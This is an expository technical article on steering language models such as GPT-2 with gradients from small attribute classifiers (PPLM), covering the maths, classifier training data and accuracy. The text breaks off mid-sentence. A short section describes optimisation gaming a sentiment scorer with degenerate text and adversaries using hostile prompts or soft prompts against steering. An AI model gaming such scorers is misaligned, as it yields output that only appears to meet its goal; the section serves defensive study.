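# Steering language models with gradients from weak classifiers: how it works and how it fails under adversarial pressure

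## What it means to steer a language model with a classifier

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, based on the text it has received. The surrounding software picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and they stay fixed afterward. The first experiments with the technique described here used a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, with 345 million weights.

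Steering a language model with a classifier guides its text toward a wanted property, such as being cheerful, about physics, or free of insults, without rewriting the prompt or retraining the model. The classifier, a much smaller program, estimates whether the text has that property. The gradient of this estimate shows how to change the language model's internal numbers as it writes so that the estimate goes up. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced this form of control for text, and the method became known as PPLM, after the paper's title.

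### How a language model writes

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The probability of a whole text x, made of the tokens x₁ to xₙ, is a product of next-token probabilities:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

At each position the network outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, give the example of a prompt that asks for the capital of Australia. A well-trained model puts most of the probability on Canberra but leaves some for Melbourne, Sydney and Perth, so a random draw will sometimes pick one of those. Many systems therefore draw only from the few highest-scoring tokens.

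Nearly all current language models are transformers, which use a series of layers to turn input tokens into output scores. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations or latents, for each token. Unlike the weights, which are the same for every text, the activations depend on the text the model is processing.

Three kinds of vector matter for steering. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) explains that each layer computes a query, a key and a value from every token. The layer compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. This is how earlier words influence later ones. The software stores the old keys and values in the key-value history to avoid computing them again at each step. The history holds the prompt's keys and values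 before the first new token appears, and each new token then adds its own in every layer.

*Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) treats this history as the model's memory state, and the notation of Dathathri and colleagues has the same shape. With Hₜ for the history at step t,

(oₜ₊₁, Hₜ₊₁) = LM(xₜ, Hₜ)

where o is the output of the last layer, from which the next token's scores follow. Apart from the current token, the past reaches the future only through Hₜ. Whoever edits Hₜ can therefore change what the model writes next without touching a weight or a word already on the page. PPLM edits the history and no other activations for this reason, and its inventors describe the edits as gradual reinterpretations of the past.

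### What the classifier's gradient provides

An attribute classifier takes a text, or the activations that the language model has computed for it, and returns the probability that the text has some attribute a, such as positive sentiment. The simplest version multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

p(a | h) = σ(w · h + b)

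Here h stands for the activations, w and b for the learned numbers, and σ for the logistic function, which does the squeezing.

The gradient of log p(a | h) has one entry per activation, giving the rate at which the classifier's log-probability changes as that activation increases. For the formula above, the gradient is (1 − p) · w, so it always points in the direction of w and shrinks as p approaches 1. Steering uses this gradient to adjust the activations while the model's weights stay fixed, whereas training uses gradients to adjust the weights. The size of the adjustment in steering depends on the step size and the number of steps.

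At the layer where a linear classifier reads its input, this direction is the same for every text. It then resembles a steering vector, which is used in much of the activation steering that *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) surveys. To make a steering vector, researchers take the difference between activations under opposing prompts, then add it during generation. PPLM instead uses backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients layer by layer, to compute the gradient at the language model's keys and values. That gradient depends on the text so far.

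A gradient is also local. It describes the effect of a very small change and guarantees nothing about a large one.

### Bayes' rule and the problem of sampling

The argument for combining the two models is one line of probability theory. Bayes' rule gives the distribution of texts that have the attribute:

p(x | a) = p(x) · p(a | x) / p(a)

The denominator is the same for every text, so p(x | a) is proportional to p(x) · p(a | x). The language model supplies p(x) and the classifier supplies p(a | x). Together they define a third model that writes text with the attribute and needs no training of its own.

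Suppose a model can continue a restaurant review in only three ways, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a classifier puts the chance that each is positive at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Multiplying each probability by its classifier score gives 0.06, 0.15 and 0.09, and dividing by their sum, 0.30, gives new probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The second continuation is now the most likely. The third has the highest classifier score, but it ranks below the second because the model gave it a low probability. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, call such a formula a product of experts, in which each factor imposes a soft constraint and a good result has to satisfy both.

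Real models have far more than three possible continuations. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) describes the direct method, which is to list every continuation, weight each by the classifier's estimate and renormalise. The number of continuations of a given length is the vocabulary size raised to the power of that length. CTRL has a vocabulary of roughly 250,000 tokens, so it has about 10¹⁰⁸ possible continuations of twenty tokens.

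Going one token at a time does not remove the difficulty. Applied to a single step, Bayes' rule reads

p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, a) ∝ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) · p(a | x₁, …, xᵢ)

and the last factor looks harmless. But it is the probability that the finished text will have the attribute, given only its beginning. A review that opens with a complaint may end in praise. The exact value is an average over everything the model might still write, and *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) calls such quantities intractable for standard language models for the same reason.

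Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove this for constraints of form. Even requiring a text to end at an exact length can make the exact computation #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. They construct an artificial model that writes m random bits, one true-or-false value for each of a formula's m variables. The model then stops immediately if those values make the formula true and continues otherwise. The probability that it stops at that point equals the share of assignments that satisfy the formula, so computing this probability also gives the number of solutions.

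This is a worst-case result about a contrived model, so it does not show that steering GPT-2 exactly with a sentiment classifier is intractable. But unless #P-hard problems can be solved efficiently, no method can be both exact and efficient for every model. Pachet and Roy add that practical shortcuts distort the target distribution in ways that users generally cannot see. Conditioning on a beginning is easy by comparison because the model continues from it as it would from any prompt.

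Rejection sampling is one exact method. It draws complete texts from the language model and keeps each with probability p(a | x). Yang and Klein (2021) point out in *FUDGE* that this may be inefficient. If one text in a thousand has the attribute, it takes a thousand drafts on average to get one. Gradient steering tries to make the model produce such texts more often, but it is not exact.

### From images to text

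The plug-and-play idea came from image generation, in a paper that Nguyen and colleagues circulated in 2016 and presented at a computer-vision conference in 2017. Their system pairs an image generator with a separate classifier and improves an image in repeated small steps. Each step combines a move towards images that look realistic in general, a move towards images that the classifier assigns to the chosen class, and a little random noise for variety. Because the classifier is replaceable, a generator trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted mostly by object, could produce ballrooms and jail cells once the researchers plugged in a classifier of places.

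The same procedure can't be applied directly to text because tokens are discrete. The token "table" can't be made slightly more positive the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. Dathathri and colleagues avoided this problem by applying the gradient steps to the model's continuous activations and then sampling a token. A strength setting controls how far the activations move, and setting it to zero leaves the original model unchanged.

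Other approaches to the same goal intervene elsewhere:

- Control codes enter during training. CTRL, with 1.63 billion parameters, learned from text that carried labels such as its source, and a new code means more training. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, soften that commitment by training a model on 844 broad controls from the start.
- Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model towards the attribute, which changes its weights and usually has to happen again for each new attribute.
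- Reweighting, the approach of FUDGE, leaves the activations alone and multiplies the probability of each candidate token by a classifier's estimate that the finished text will have the attribute.

### Three senses of "weak"

PPLM was meant to let a very modest classifier steer a large model. Whether such a classifier is "weak" depends on how we measure weakness.

A weak classifier can be one with few parameters. Dathathri and colleagues use single-layer classifiers with about a thousand parameters per attribute to steer a language model with 345 million. Their simplest attribute model is a list of topic words with no parameters, and its score is the logarithm of the total probability that the language model gives to those words.

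"Weak" can also mean that the classifier was trained on few examples. The word list is again an extreme case, since it needs no labelled texts, only a person to choose the words. A single-layer classifier may have been trained on a few dozen sentences or several hundred thousand, so you can't tell from its size how much data it learned from.

"Weak" can also mean inaccurate, and a classifier's size and amount of training data are poor predictors of its accuracy. In *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models*, Madotto, Ishii and colleagues (2020) trained the same kind of linear classifier for several tasks, using the activations of DialoGPT, a model of Reddit conversations. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found, and have a maximum of 100.

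| Task | Training samples | F1 on test data | Best published F1 at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment in five grades (SST-5) | 318,582 | 47.0 | 55.5 |
| News topic in four classes (AG News) | 120,000 | 90.7 | 95.4 |

The sentiment classifier had more than twice the data and did far worse. This is partly because the task is hard, as the best system at the time scored only 55.5. Overfitting also seems to have contributed, since the same classifier scored 77.7 on its own training data. The low score may overstate the problem for steering, because Madotto and colleagues steered only towards the two extreme grades, and confusing neighbouring grades may do little harm when steering towards "very positive".

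A small classifier is sometimes inaccurate because it can't easily extract the information it needs from its input. Yang and Klein built predictors of metre and rhyme for PPLM on GPT-2's last hidden layer and found them "very poor". They guessed that the layer does not hold such information in an easily extractable form. The predictors for their own method read the raw text instead.

All these scores are measured on human-written text. Steering produces activations that may never occur with ordinary text, so a classifier can be strong by all three standards and still be wrong about them.

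### Two kinds of adversarial pressure

Steering itself puts one kind of adversarial pressure on the classifier, because following the gradient searches for anything that raises the classifier's score. Text that the classifier misjudges raises the score as effectively as text that really has the attribute. Nguyen and colleagues describe "fooling" images that nobody can recognise but that a classifier assigns to a class with high confidence. The factor p(x) in Bayes' rule is meant to keep the search among realistic examples. Dathathri and colleagues warn that their own procedure, if left unchecked, soon produces fooling text as well.

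*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) gives an example from a related method. The researchers optimised a model's weights against a sentiment scorer without the usual penalty for straying from natural language. Although nobody was attacking the system, the model produced strings such as "easily easily easily!", and the scorer rated its output 99.97% positive.

The other kind of pressure comes from an adversary who uses hostile prompts. Castillo and colleagues define this adversary as someone who controls the model's inputs. In one version, the attacker optimises the wording of a prompt without access to the model's internals. In a stronger version, the attacker has that access and optimises a "soft prompt", a series of input vectors that need not correspond to words.

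They explain the power of context using the example of a model trained on both Wikipedia and Reddit. An ordinary language model has to infer from the preceding text which source it is continuing, so whoever writes that text controls the inference, and a few Reddit-like sentences can shift it toward Reddit. A PPLM-style method has the same problem because the key-value history already contains the keys and values from the attacker's prompt when steering begins.

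These pressures call for different tests. A test of optimisation pressure uses ordinary prompts and increases the steering strength. An independent evaluator, either a human rater or a classifier not used for steering, then judges the attribute and the quality of the text. The steering classifier's own score can't be used as evidence here, because steering directly raises it. A test of resistance to hostile prompts keeps the steering strength fixed, varies the attack, and measures how often the unwanted content appears. The results depend heavily on whether the attacker prepared the prompts without regard to the steering or optimised them against the steered model.

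A good result on either test is little evidence of a good result on the other. When a prompt resists steering, the usual response is to steer harder, which increases the pressure on the classifier. A model that resists attacks only at high steering strength may be producing gibberish at that strength. A low attack success rate will not reveal this, because gibberish rarely contains the unwanted content.

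## Building the classifier: type, training data and accuracy

Dathathri and colleagues built two types of attribute classifier for PPLM: a list of words and a single linear layer trained on labelled text.

### Word lists

For some topics it is enough to write down words that belong to them. Dathathri and colleagues took lists from a website of themed vocabulary and used them for science, the military, law, computers, space, politics and religion. The space list has 18 words, including "planet", "orbit" and "astronaut". The score, the log of the words' total probability as the next token, is

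log p(a | x) = log( p(w₁) + p(w₂) + … + p(wₖ) )

Suppose the model gives "star" a probability of 0.02, "moon" 0.004 and the other sixteen words a combined 0.001. The total is 0.025, and its natural logarithm is about −3.7. Despite the notation, this number measures how likely the next word is to be one of the eighteen, not whether the passage is about space. An account of the moon landing therefore scores low wherever the next word is likely to be "the" or "of".

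The gradient is largest for listed words that already fit the sentence, so "astronaut" gets almost no push in the middle of a recipe. If P is the total probability of the listed words and p(w) is the probability of word w, raising the language model's output score for a listed word w changes log P at the rate p(w)/P − p(w). For an unlisted word v, the rate is −p(v). In the example, the rate is 0.78 for "star", 0.16 for "moon" and 0.04 for the other sixteen words together, so a long list often works like a short one.

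PPLM changes the keys and values rather than these output scores, so related words become more likely too. In one sample that Dathathri and colleagues steered towards science, the words "question" and "philosophers" appeared before the first listed word, "laws".

A word list doesn't separate the different meanings of a word. "Space" is on the space list, and when GPT-2 was steered towards that topic from the opening "The pizza", it wrote about a restaurant with seating space for "two additional space spaces". The military list includes "company", "leave", "major" and "private", all of which have civilian uses. A word that the vocabulary splits into several tokens has no single next-token probability, so it doesn't fit the formula. Some attributes also can't be identified from individual words. For example, a list of cheerful adjectives can't distinguish "good" from "not good".

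### A single linear layer

For attributes like these, Dathathri and colleagues train a classifier on labelled examples. Each example passes through GPT-2, which produces one output vector per token at its last layer. The classifier averages these vectors over the length of the text,

ō = (o₁ + o₂ + … + oₜ) / t

and a linear layer turns the average into one score per class, from which the softmax function computes probabilities. Training adjusts only this layer.

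With vectors of width e and a classes, the layer has e × a weights and a offsets. GPT-2 medium (345 million weights) has a width of 1,024, so a two-class classifier has 1,024 × 2 + 2 = 2,050 parameters, or one for every 168,000 weights in the language model. A five-class classifier has 5,125. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two sets of weights, so the classifier is equivalent to the logistic formula σ(w · h + b) with the averaged vector in place of h.

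The researchers trained the sentiment classifier on the graded film reviews in SST-5 and the toxicity classifier on the online comments in Jigsaw's Toxic Comment Classification Challenge. They also trained a clickbait classifier.

Averaging lets the same small layer handle texts of any length, but each new token then has less influence than the last. The fiftieth token makes up 2% of the average. The gradient that reaches the classifier's input through that token shrinks in proportion, although PPLM largely cancels this by rescaling the gradients in the next step. Averaging also creates a mismatch between training and steering that is harder to correct. The labels describe complete texts, but steering applies the classifier to unfinished ones, whose averages may be of a kind that was rare in training.

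The layer works only with GPT-2 because it takes that model's output vectors as input. Someone who switches to another language model can keep the labelled texts but has to compute new vectors and train a new layer.

### What more labelled text buys

A linear classifier has a direction, w, and a threshold, set by b. Its accuracy depends on both, but steering depends mainly on the direction, because the threshold affects only the size of the gradient. Accuracy is therefore an indirect measure of how useful the classifier is for steering.

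Suppose that activations have 1,024 dimensions and that texts with and without the attribute form two clouds of points. Each cloud has a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension, and their centres are Δ = 2 apart. The true direction is the line from one centre to the other. We can estimate it by averaging n examples from each class and subtracting one average from the other.

An average of n examples misses its true centre by a random error with variance 1/n in each dimension. The errors of the two averages add, which gives 2/n per dimension, so over d dimensions the squared length of the total error is about 2d/n. When d is large, nearly all of this error is at right angles to the true direction, simply because there are 1,023 ways to be at right angles to it and one way to lie along it. By Pythagoras the estimated vector has length √(Δ² + 2d/n), of which Δ points the right way. The cosine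 of the angle θ between the estimate and the truth is then

cos θ ≈ Δ / √(Δ² + 2d/n) = 1 / √(1 + 512/n)

for the numbers chosen here. A cosine of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

The same angle determines the accuracy. Along the estimated direction, the two centres are only Δ cos θ apart, while each cloud still has a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is halfway between the centres, so the classifier misclassifies any point that lies more than half that distance from its own centre towards the other. Its accuracy is therefore Φ(Δ cos θ / 2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Here Δ = 2, so the accuracy is Φ(cos θ).

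| Examples per class | Cosine with true direction | Angle | Accuracy | Sideways movement per unit of correct movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 | 66° | 65.7% | 2.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.81 | 36° | 79.2% | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 13° | 83.5% | 0.23 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0° | 84.1% | 0 |

Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 examples per class raises accuracy by about four points and cuts the sideways movement in steering by more than two thirds. A classifier with 79% accuracy is only five points below the 84% ceiling, but its direction is 36 degrees off.

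The gap in accuracy is even less informative when the classes are easy to tell apart. If the centres are 6 standard deviations apart instead of 2, the accuracy with 100 examples per class is 99.2%, against a maximum of 99.9%, but the direction is still off by 37 degrees. Almost any direction roughly aligned with the correct one separates such classes well, so a near-perfect test score is weak evidence of which direction the classifier found.

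The sideways movement may do less damage than its size suggests. In this example it is random and spreads over 1,023 dimensions, so it typically shifts any other single property of the text, such as formality, by about a thirtieth of its size. Still, someone with 100 examples per class has to move the activations almost 5 units in all to move them 2 units in the right direction. A real language model tolerates sideways movement less well than the evenly spread clouds in this example, since small changes in some dimensions may strongly affect later layers while changes in others have little effect.

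A separate problem, which more data cannot fix, arises when activations vary more in some dimensions than in others. Training for accuracy leads the classifier to rely on dimensions with little noise, even if the attribute barely changes them. For example, the class centres might be 2 apart in one dimension, with a standard deviation of 2, and 0.5 apart in another, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best linear classifier is then right 99.5% of the time, but it relies almost entirely on the second dimension. The cosine between its direction and the line joining the centres is only 0.25. Its gradient would push activations far along the second dimension, where real texts with the attribute hardly differ from the rest.

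### Estimating the error in the direction

The true direction is unknown for real activations, but the data give evidence of how well an estimate has converged. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) studied several measures of this on steering vectors, which they computed as the average difference between activations for matched answers. The most successful measure was a signal-to-noise ratio, defined as the squared length of the difference vector divided by the sum of the two classes' total variances.

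The researchers tested six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters, on 38 multiple-choice datasets about personality traits, truthfulness and safety. They used half of each dataset to build the vector and the other half to test it. They added the vector at several strengths and recorded how much the model came to prefer the target answer. They call the slope of this preference against the vector's strength steerability. The correlation between steerability and the signal-to-noise ratio was between 0.69 and 0.82, depending on the model, and 0.74 across all models after they controlled for differences between datasets.

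Some of that correlation may be mechanical. The vector's length is the numerator of the ratio, and a longer vector also moves the activations further at the same strength setting, which by itself tends to make the slope steeper. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested this on the personality datasets and found that the full ratio predicted steerability better than the squared length alone in five of the six models. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, and they studied vectors computed from averages rather than the gradients of trained classifiers.

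They also ran a simulation in which they knew the true direction, with 400 pairs of examples per setting and 6,000 runs in all. There the rank correlation between the ratio and the cosine with the true direction was 0.91. The reasoning from the constructed example explains why it should be high. For n independent examples per class,

cos θ ≈ √(1 − 1/(n × ratio))

so with n fixed at 400, a higher ratio goes with a better estimate almost by arithmetic. The formula is also a warning about comparing datasets of different sizes. In the constructed example the ratio is about 0.012 with 100 examples per class and 0.002 with 10,000, because random error lengthens the estimated vector. The smaller dataset has the higher ratio and much the worse direction.

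Another check, which also works for a trained linear layer, is to split the labelled data randomly into two halves, train a classifier on each and compute the cosine between their directions. For the difference-of-averages method in the constructed example, the cosine would be 0.91 with halves of 10,000 examples per class, 0.49 with halves of 1,000, and 0.09 with halves of 100, where the directions are almost unrelated. This check detects only random error. If both halves share a bias, the two directions will be wrong in the same way and the cosine can still be high.

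### Experiments with different amounts of data

The most systematic figures on the number of labels come from *PCAE* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2022), a method that uses no classifier gradient. It first trains an auto-encoder, a network that compresses a sentence into a short vector and then reconstructs the sentence from it, on unlabelled text. It then adds a small network that combines the vector with a class label, and trains this network together with the part of the auto-encoder that writes the sentence, so the labels change the weights of the generator itself.

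Tu and colleagues drew 100, 300, 500, 800 or 1,000 labelled examples per class from restaurant and business reviews, news headlines and Yahoo questions. They tried two generators, one trained only on their own unlabelled data and the other built on BART, a pre-trained language model. They used a separate classifier, trained on 5,000 examples per class, to check whether the generated sentences had the requested label.

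| Labelled examples per class | Sentiment, trained from scratch | Sentiment, BART | Ten topics, trained from scratch | Ten topics, BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70.7% | 89.1% | 14.8% | 33.0% |
| 300 | 82.2% | 92.4% | 18.4% | 28.6% |
| 500 | 90.4% | 95.3% | 22.3% | 27.5% |
| 800 | 90.8% | 97.5% | 27.6% | 31.3% |
| 1,000 | 91.1% | 95.5% | 30.3% | 24.1% |

The generator trained from scratch became more accurate with every addition of labels, though on sentiment nearly all of the gain came before 500 per class. BART was already at 89% with 100 labels and had little left to gain. On ten topics, BART did worse with 1,000 examples per class than with 100, which the extra labels are unlikely to explain. These are single figures without error bars, and the researchers chose the learning rate for each task and trained the BART version until its accuracy peaked, so swings of several points may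 reflect tuning and chance. The broader pattern, that a pretrained generator needs fewer labels to learn a simple distinction, is more believable.

*Plug and Play with Prompts* (Ajwani, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses a classifier's gradient to train 30 vectors before any steered text is generated. These vectors are placed in front of the input and act like an instruction. They stay the same for every text, whereas PPLM computes a new gradient at each token. The classifier is a complete GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and the model it steers is GPT-2 Large, with 774 million.

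They describe the method as working with a few hundred training examples, and that number needs care. The 480 examples are sentence openings, which the researchers generated with GPT-4 and used to train the 30 vectors. The classifiers had learned from far more data:

| Attribute and dataset | Labelled examples for the classifier | Generated texts with the target style |
|---|---|---|
| Formality (GYAFC) | 96,000 | 82.3% |
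| Sentiment (Yelp) | 36,000 | 57.3% |
| Sentiment (SST-5) | 6,000 | 61.5% |
| Toxicity (Jigsaw) | 4,000 | 58.9% |

The last column gives the result for one sample per opening, as judged by an external classifier. Formality had the most data and the best result, but Yelp had six times as much data as SST-5 and did slightly worse. Each test set held only 64 openings, so the three lower figures are practically indistinguishable. The tasks also differ in difficulty and in their test openings. Ajwani and colleagues did not vary the amount of classifier data within a task, so their results do not show how much it contributed.

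More recent work tries to extract a direction from a few dozen examples. *COLD-Steer* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) estimates how fine-tuning on a handful of examples would shift the model's activations, then adds that shift to the activations without fine-tuning the model. The better of its two versions computes the gradient of the language model's own training loss on the examples. It then runs each new prompt twice, once with the original weights and once with weights moved very slightly along that gradient, and scales up the difference between the two sets of activations. This version doesn't use an attribute classifier.

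With 50 examples, the method raised the share of multiple-choice questions on which Llama-2-7b-chat preferred the target answer from 62% to 98% for refusing requests, and from 70% to 96% for hallucination. The average-difference steering vector reached 74% and 86%, respectively. On a third behaviour, a preference for immediate rewards, the method lowered the share from 76% to 60%. The rival methods that train a vector or small network had only two passes over the 50 examples, which may be too few for them to reach their best performance.

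Sharma and Trivedi also varied the number of examples and found accuracy largely stable for most behaviours. They ran this test on the version of Llama 2 without chat training, where the method was much less effective. With 50 pairs of contrasting answers, the steered model's accuracy was the same as the unsteered model's on three of the seven behaviours: 52% on coordination with other AI systems, 58% on corrigibility and 52% on sycophancy. For these behaviours, accuracy may have been stable because even 50 examples had no effect, which fits the results at least as well as the explanation that ten were enough.

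None of these five studies varies the accuracy of an attribute classifier while holding the rest of the steering fixed. Tu and colleagues vary the labels, but use them to train the generator. Sharma and Trivedi vary the examples, but use no classifier. Bhattarai and Alhanai vary the dataset but not its size. The missing experiment would take little compute by current standards. It would involve training the same linear layer on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples per class, steering the same openings with the same step size and random seeds, and having an independent evaluator judge the texts. Until someone reports such a test, the evidence linking a classifier's accuracy to the quality of its steering consists of geometric arguments like the one above and comparisons in which several things change at once.

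### Training on one kind of text and steering another

Labelled data rarely match the text a model will write. Dathathri and colleagues trained their sentiment classifier on film reviews, then used it to steer continuations of openings such as "The potato", "The lake" and "The country". The samples became more positive or negative as intended, and they concluded that a classifier from a different domain "can still provide meaningful gradients".

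The samples also drift towards reviews. Without steering, the model continued "The chicken" with a sentence about a grill and then moved on to a property development in Portland. With positive steering, it wrote a restaurant review that praised the sauce twice. It continued "The country" with an advertisement for a painting event when steered the same way. In the clearest case, the steered model followed "The food is awful" with lavish praise for the music and story of a rock musical. The researchers chose which few samples to print, so we can't tell from them how often this happens. But they are what one would expect if the classifier had learned to detect the style of a glowing show review along with positive sentiment.

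The constructed example can show how this happens. Suppose that in the training data the class centres lie 2 units apart along the direction for sentiment and 1 unit apart along a direction for genre, because positive examples happened to contain more review-like language. With unlimited data, the classifier learns the combined direction, which is 27 degrees away from sentiment alone. Its accuracy on held-out text from the same collection is 86.8%, compared with 84.1% for a classifier that uses only the sentiment direction. On text where sentiment and genre are unrelated, the biased classifier's accuracy drops to 81.4%, below that of the sentiment-only classifier. Choosing between the two by held-out accuracy would therefore select the one that steers worse.

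Unlike random error, this error will not shrink with more data of the same sort. All of its sideways movement also goes into one recognisable change of genre, rather than being spread thinly over a thousand dimensions.

The format of the examples matters as well as their subject. Sharma and Trivedi used multiple-choice examples to steer free-form answers, which GPT-5-mini rated from 0 to 10 for the target behaviour. On refusal, the average rating rose only from 4.88 to 4.92, although the share of correct choices had risen from 62% to 98%. On hallucination, the rating rose from 2.98 to 3.32. They attribute the low ratings to the mismatch between multiple-choice examples and open-ended writing. They also steered only the first generated token in this test, so the mismatch may not be the whole explanation.

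Ajwani and colleagues tried to match the domains instead. They used openings about restaurants, shops and hotels for the classifier trained on Yelp, and openings of conversations for formality. They also tested 4,800 general openings unrelated to the classifier's data. Control improved as they increased the number of trained vectors from 25 to 150, and with larger versions of GPT-2. The general set was ten times the size of the matched one and used more vectors, so the two results don't show how much the mismatch affected control.

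### Choosing a classifier and checking it

A word list suits a topic with a distinctive vocabulary. It is easy to build and can't inherit bias from training data, although its author can introduce some. Before steering, it helps to run the unsteered model on typical prompts and record which listed words get most of the probability. If ambiguous words such as "company" and "major" account for most of the military score, they should come off the list.

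A linear layer is the natural starting point for sentiment, toxicity and other attributes that depend on how words combine. It trains quickly, and researchers can inspect its single direction and compare it between runs. A small network can capture distinctions that no straight boundary separates, but it needs more parameters. Adding one hidden layer of 128 units between GPT-2 medium's output and two classes raises the count from 2,050 to 131,458. The network's gradient also varies from text to text, which makes the split-half comparison harder and leaves more places where the classifier may be wrong in ways that steering can exploit.

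Some attributes may be hard to extract from the chosen layer, as Yang and Klein suspected of metre and rhyme. The classifier can instead read an earlier layer or the tokens themselves. Ajwani and colleagues use a classifier that reads tokens. A gradient can't pass through the choice of a token, so they replace each chosen token with a mixture of all tokens, weighted heavily towards the most likely one. This method requires the classifier and the language model to share a vocabulary.

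The number of labels needed to train a linear layer depends on how far apart the classes are and how wide the model is. Solving the cosine formula for the number of examples per class gives about 2,200 for a cosine of 0.9 in 1,024 dimensions if the class centres lie 2 standard deviations apart, and about 970 if they lie 3 apart. For a model with a width of 4,096 and a separation of 2, it gives about 8,700. These figures are only a starting point, because real activations do not vary equally in every dimension and a wider model may separate the classes better. It is more reliable to train on half the data, then on all of it, and stop collecting labels when the direction no longer changes much.

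The most useful training labels may be a small number on text from the unmodified model. Before steering, one can have that model continue a hundred of the prompts it will face, label the results by hand and compare those labels with the classifier's. With a hundred texts and an accuracy around 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a classifier that works on film reviews but fails on other text. Cutting the same texts off halfway tests whether the classifier works on unfinished writing. A large gap between training and test scores, like the one Madotto and colleagues had on film reviews, is a reason to simplify the classifier or collect more data before looking at any steered text.

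Reading the highest-scoring texts is also useful. If the top twenty are all reviews, all short or all full of exclamation marks, the gradient will probably push towards those features too. Some labelled data, preferably from a different source, should be reserved for the independent evaluator, which would otherwise repeat the classifier's mistakes.

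## Steering each token with the classifier's gradient

PPLM repeats one procedure for every token it writes. Suppose the opening is "The potato", the target is positive sentiment, and the text has reached the token xₜ. In GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, the key-value history Hₜ holds 49,152 numbers per token. The software then chooses the next token in six steps:

1. It runs the language model on xₜ and Hₜ. This forward pass gives a probability for every possible next token.
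2. The classifier estimates the probability that the text is positive, taking into account what is likely to come next.
3. A backward pass computes how the logarithm of this estimate would change with each key and value in the history.
4. The software moves the keys and values a short distance in the direction that raises the estimate. It then repeats the first three steps from the new position, and makes between 3 and 10 such updates in all.
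5. Another forward pass, on xₜ and the edited history, gives the steered probabilities for the next token.
6. The software blends these with the unsteered probabilities and draws a token from the blend.

If ΔHₜ is the total edit, the forward pass in step 5 is

(õₜ₊₁, Hₜ₊₁) = LM(xₜ, Hₜ + ΔHₜ)

where the tilde marks a steered quantity. ΔHₜ starts at zero for each new token, but earlier edits stay in place. The new history Hₜ₊₁ extends the edited one, so the next round of updates starts from keys and values that have already moved. Small edits can therefore add up over a passage.

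### The update formula

Dathathri and colleagues compute each update as

ΔHₜ ← ΔHₜ + α · g / ‖g‖^γ, with g = ∇ log p(a | Hₜ + ΔHₜ)

The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old value of ΔHₜ. The length of the gradient, ‖g‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The step size α sets how far the keys and values move, and the exponent γ sets how much the formula evens out differences in gradient length.

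With γ = 0, the step is α times the gradient. With γ = 1, the gradient is also divided by its own length, so every step has length α. The software scales each layer's gradient separately. If the gradient has length 0.5 in one layer and 0.02 in another, the first layer's step is 25 times as long as the second's with γ = 0, but both steps have length α with γ = 1. With γ = 1.5, the step length is α/√‖g‖, so a gradient of length 0.25 gives a step of length 2α and a gradient of length 4 gives one of length α/2.

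Each step changes any single number in the history very little. In GPT-2 medium, the keys and values for a history of 50 tokens contain 102,400 numbers in each layer, so a step of length 0.03, the largest in the published settings with γ = 1, changes a typical number by about 0.0001.

Unscaled steps would shrink with the classifier's gradient once the text was clearly positive. Dividing by the gradient's length with γ = 1 prevents this, so a text that the classifier already rates 99% positive gets as strong a push as one it rates 50% positive.

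Constant pressure is a particular problem for word lists, where a listed word should appear somewhere in the passage, not at every token. Dathathri and colleagues therefore divide each gradient by the largest gradient length so far in the passage. If the largest length was 4 and the current one is 0.4, the step with γ = 1 is a tenth of α. They say that this makes the updates smaller where a listed word is less likely to appear. The word-list formula uses log P, where P is the listed words' total probability, and doesn't guarantee this. The gradient of log P with respect to the model's output scores stays large when P is small and vanishes as P approaches 1. Any reduction in the updates where a listed word is unlikely would have to come from the layers between those scores and the history.

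For word lists, they also edit only the keys and values of the five most recent tokens, which they found gave more fluent passages. Each token's keys and values therefore change in at most five rounds before the token leaves the window. For classifiers, they edit the whole history.

One can steer toward several attributes at once by adding their log-probabilities and taking the gradient of the sum. The researchers combined up to four attributes this way, for instance positive sentiment with vocabulary about winter, politics and kitchens.

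PPLM is inspired by the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, a sampling procedure that combines gradient steps with random noise and then accepts or rejects the result. PPLM's update omits both the noise and the accept-or-reject step, so the only randomness comes from sampling each token. The updates therefore move towards high-scoring activations instead of sampling activations in proportion to their probability, which is one reason the resulting texts follow Bayes' rule only loosely.

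### Getting a gradient through a choice of token

The word-list score depends directly on the next-token probabilities. These change smoothly with the history, so the backward pass is straightforward. A classifier that reads output vectors needs more, because it has to judge the text with the next token included. Dathathri and colleagues define its score as

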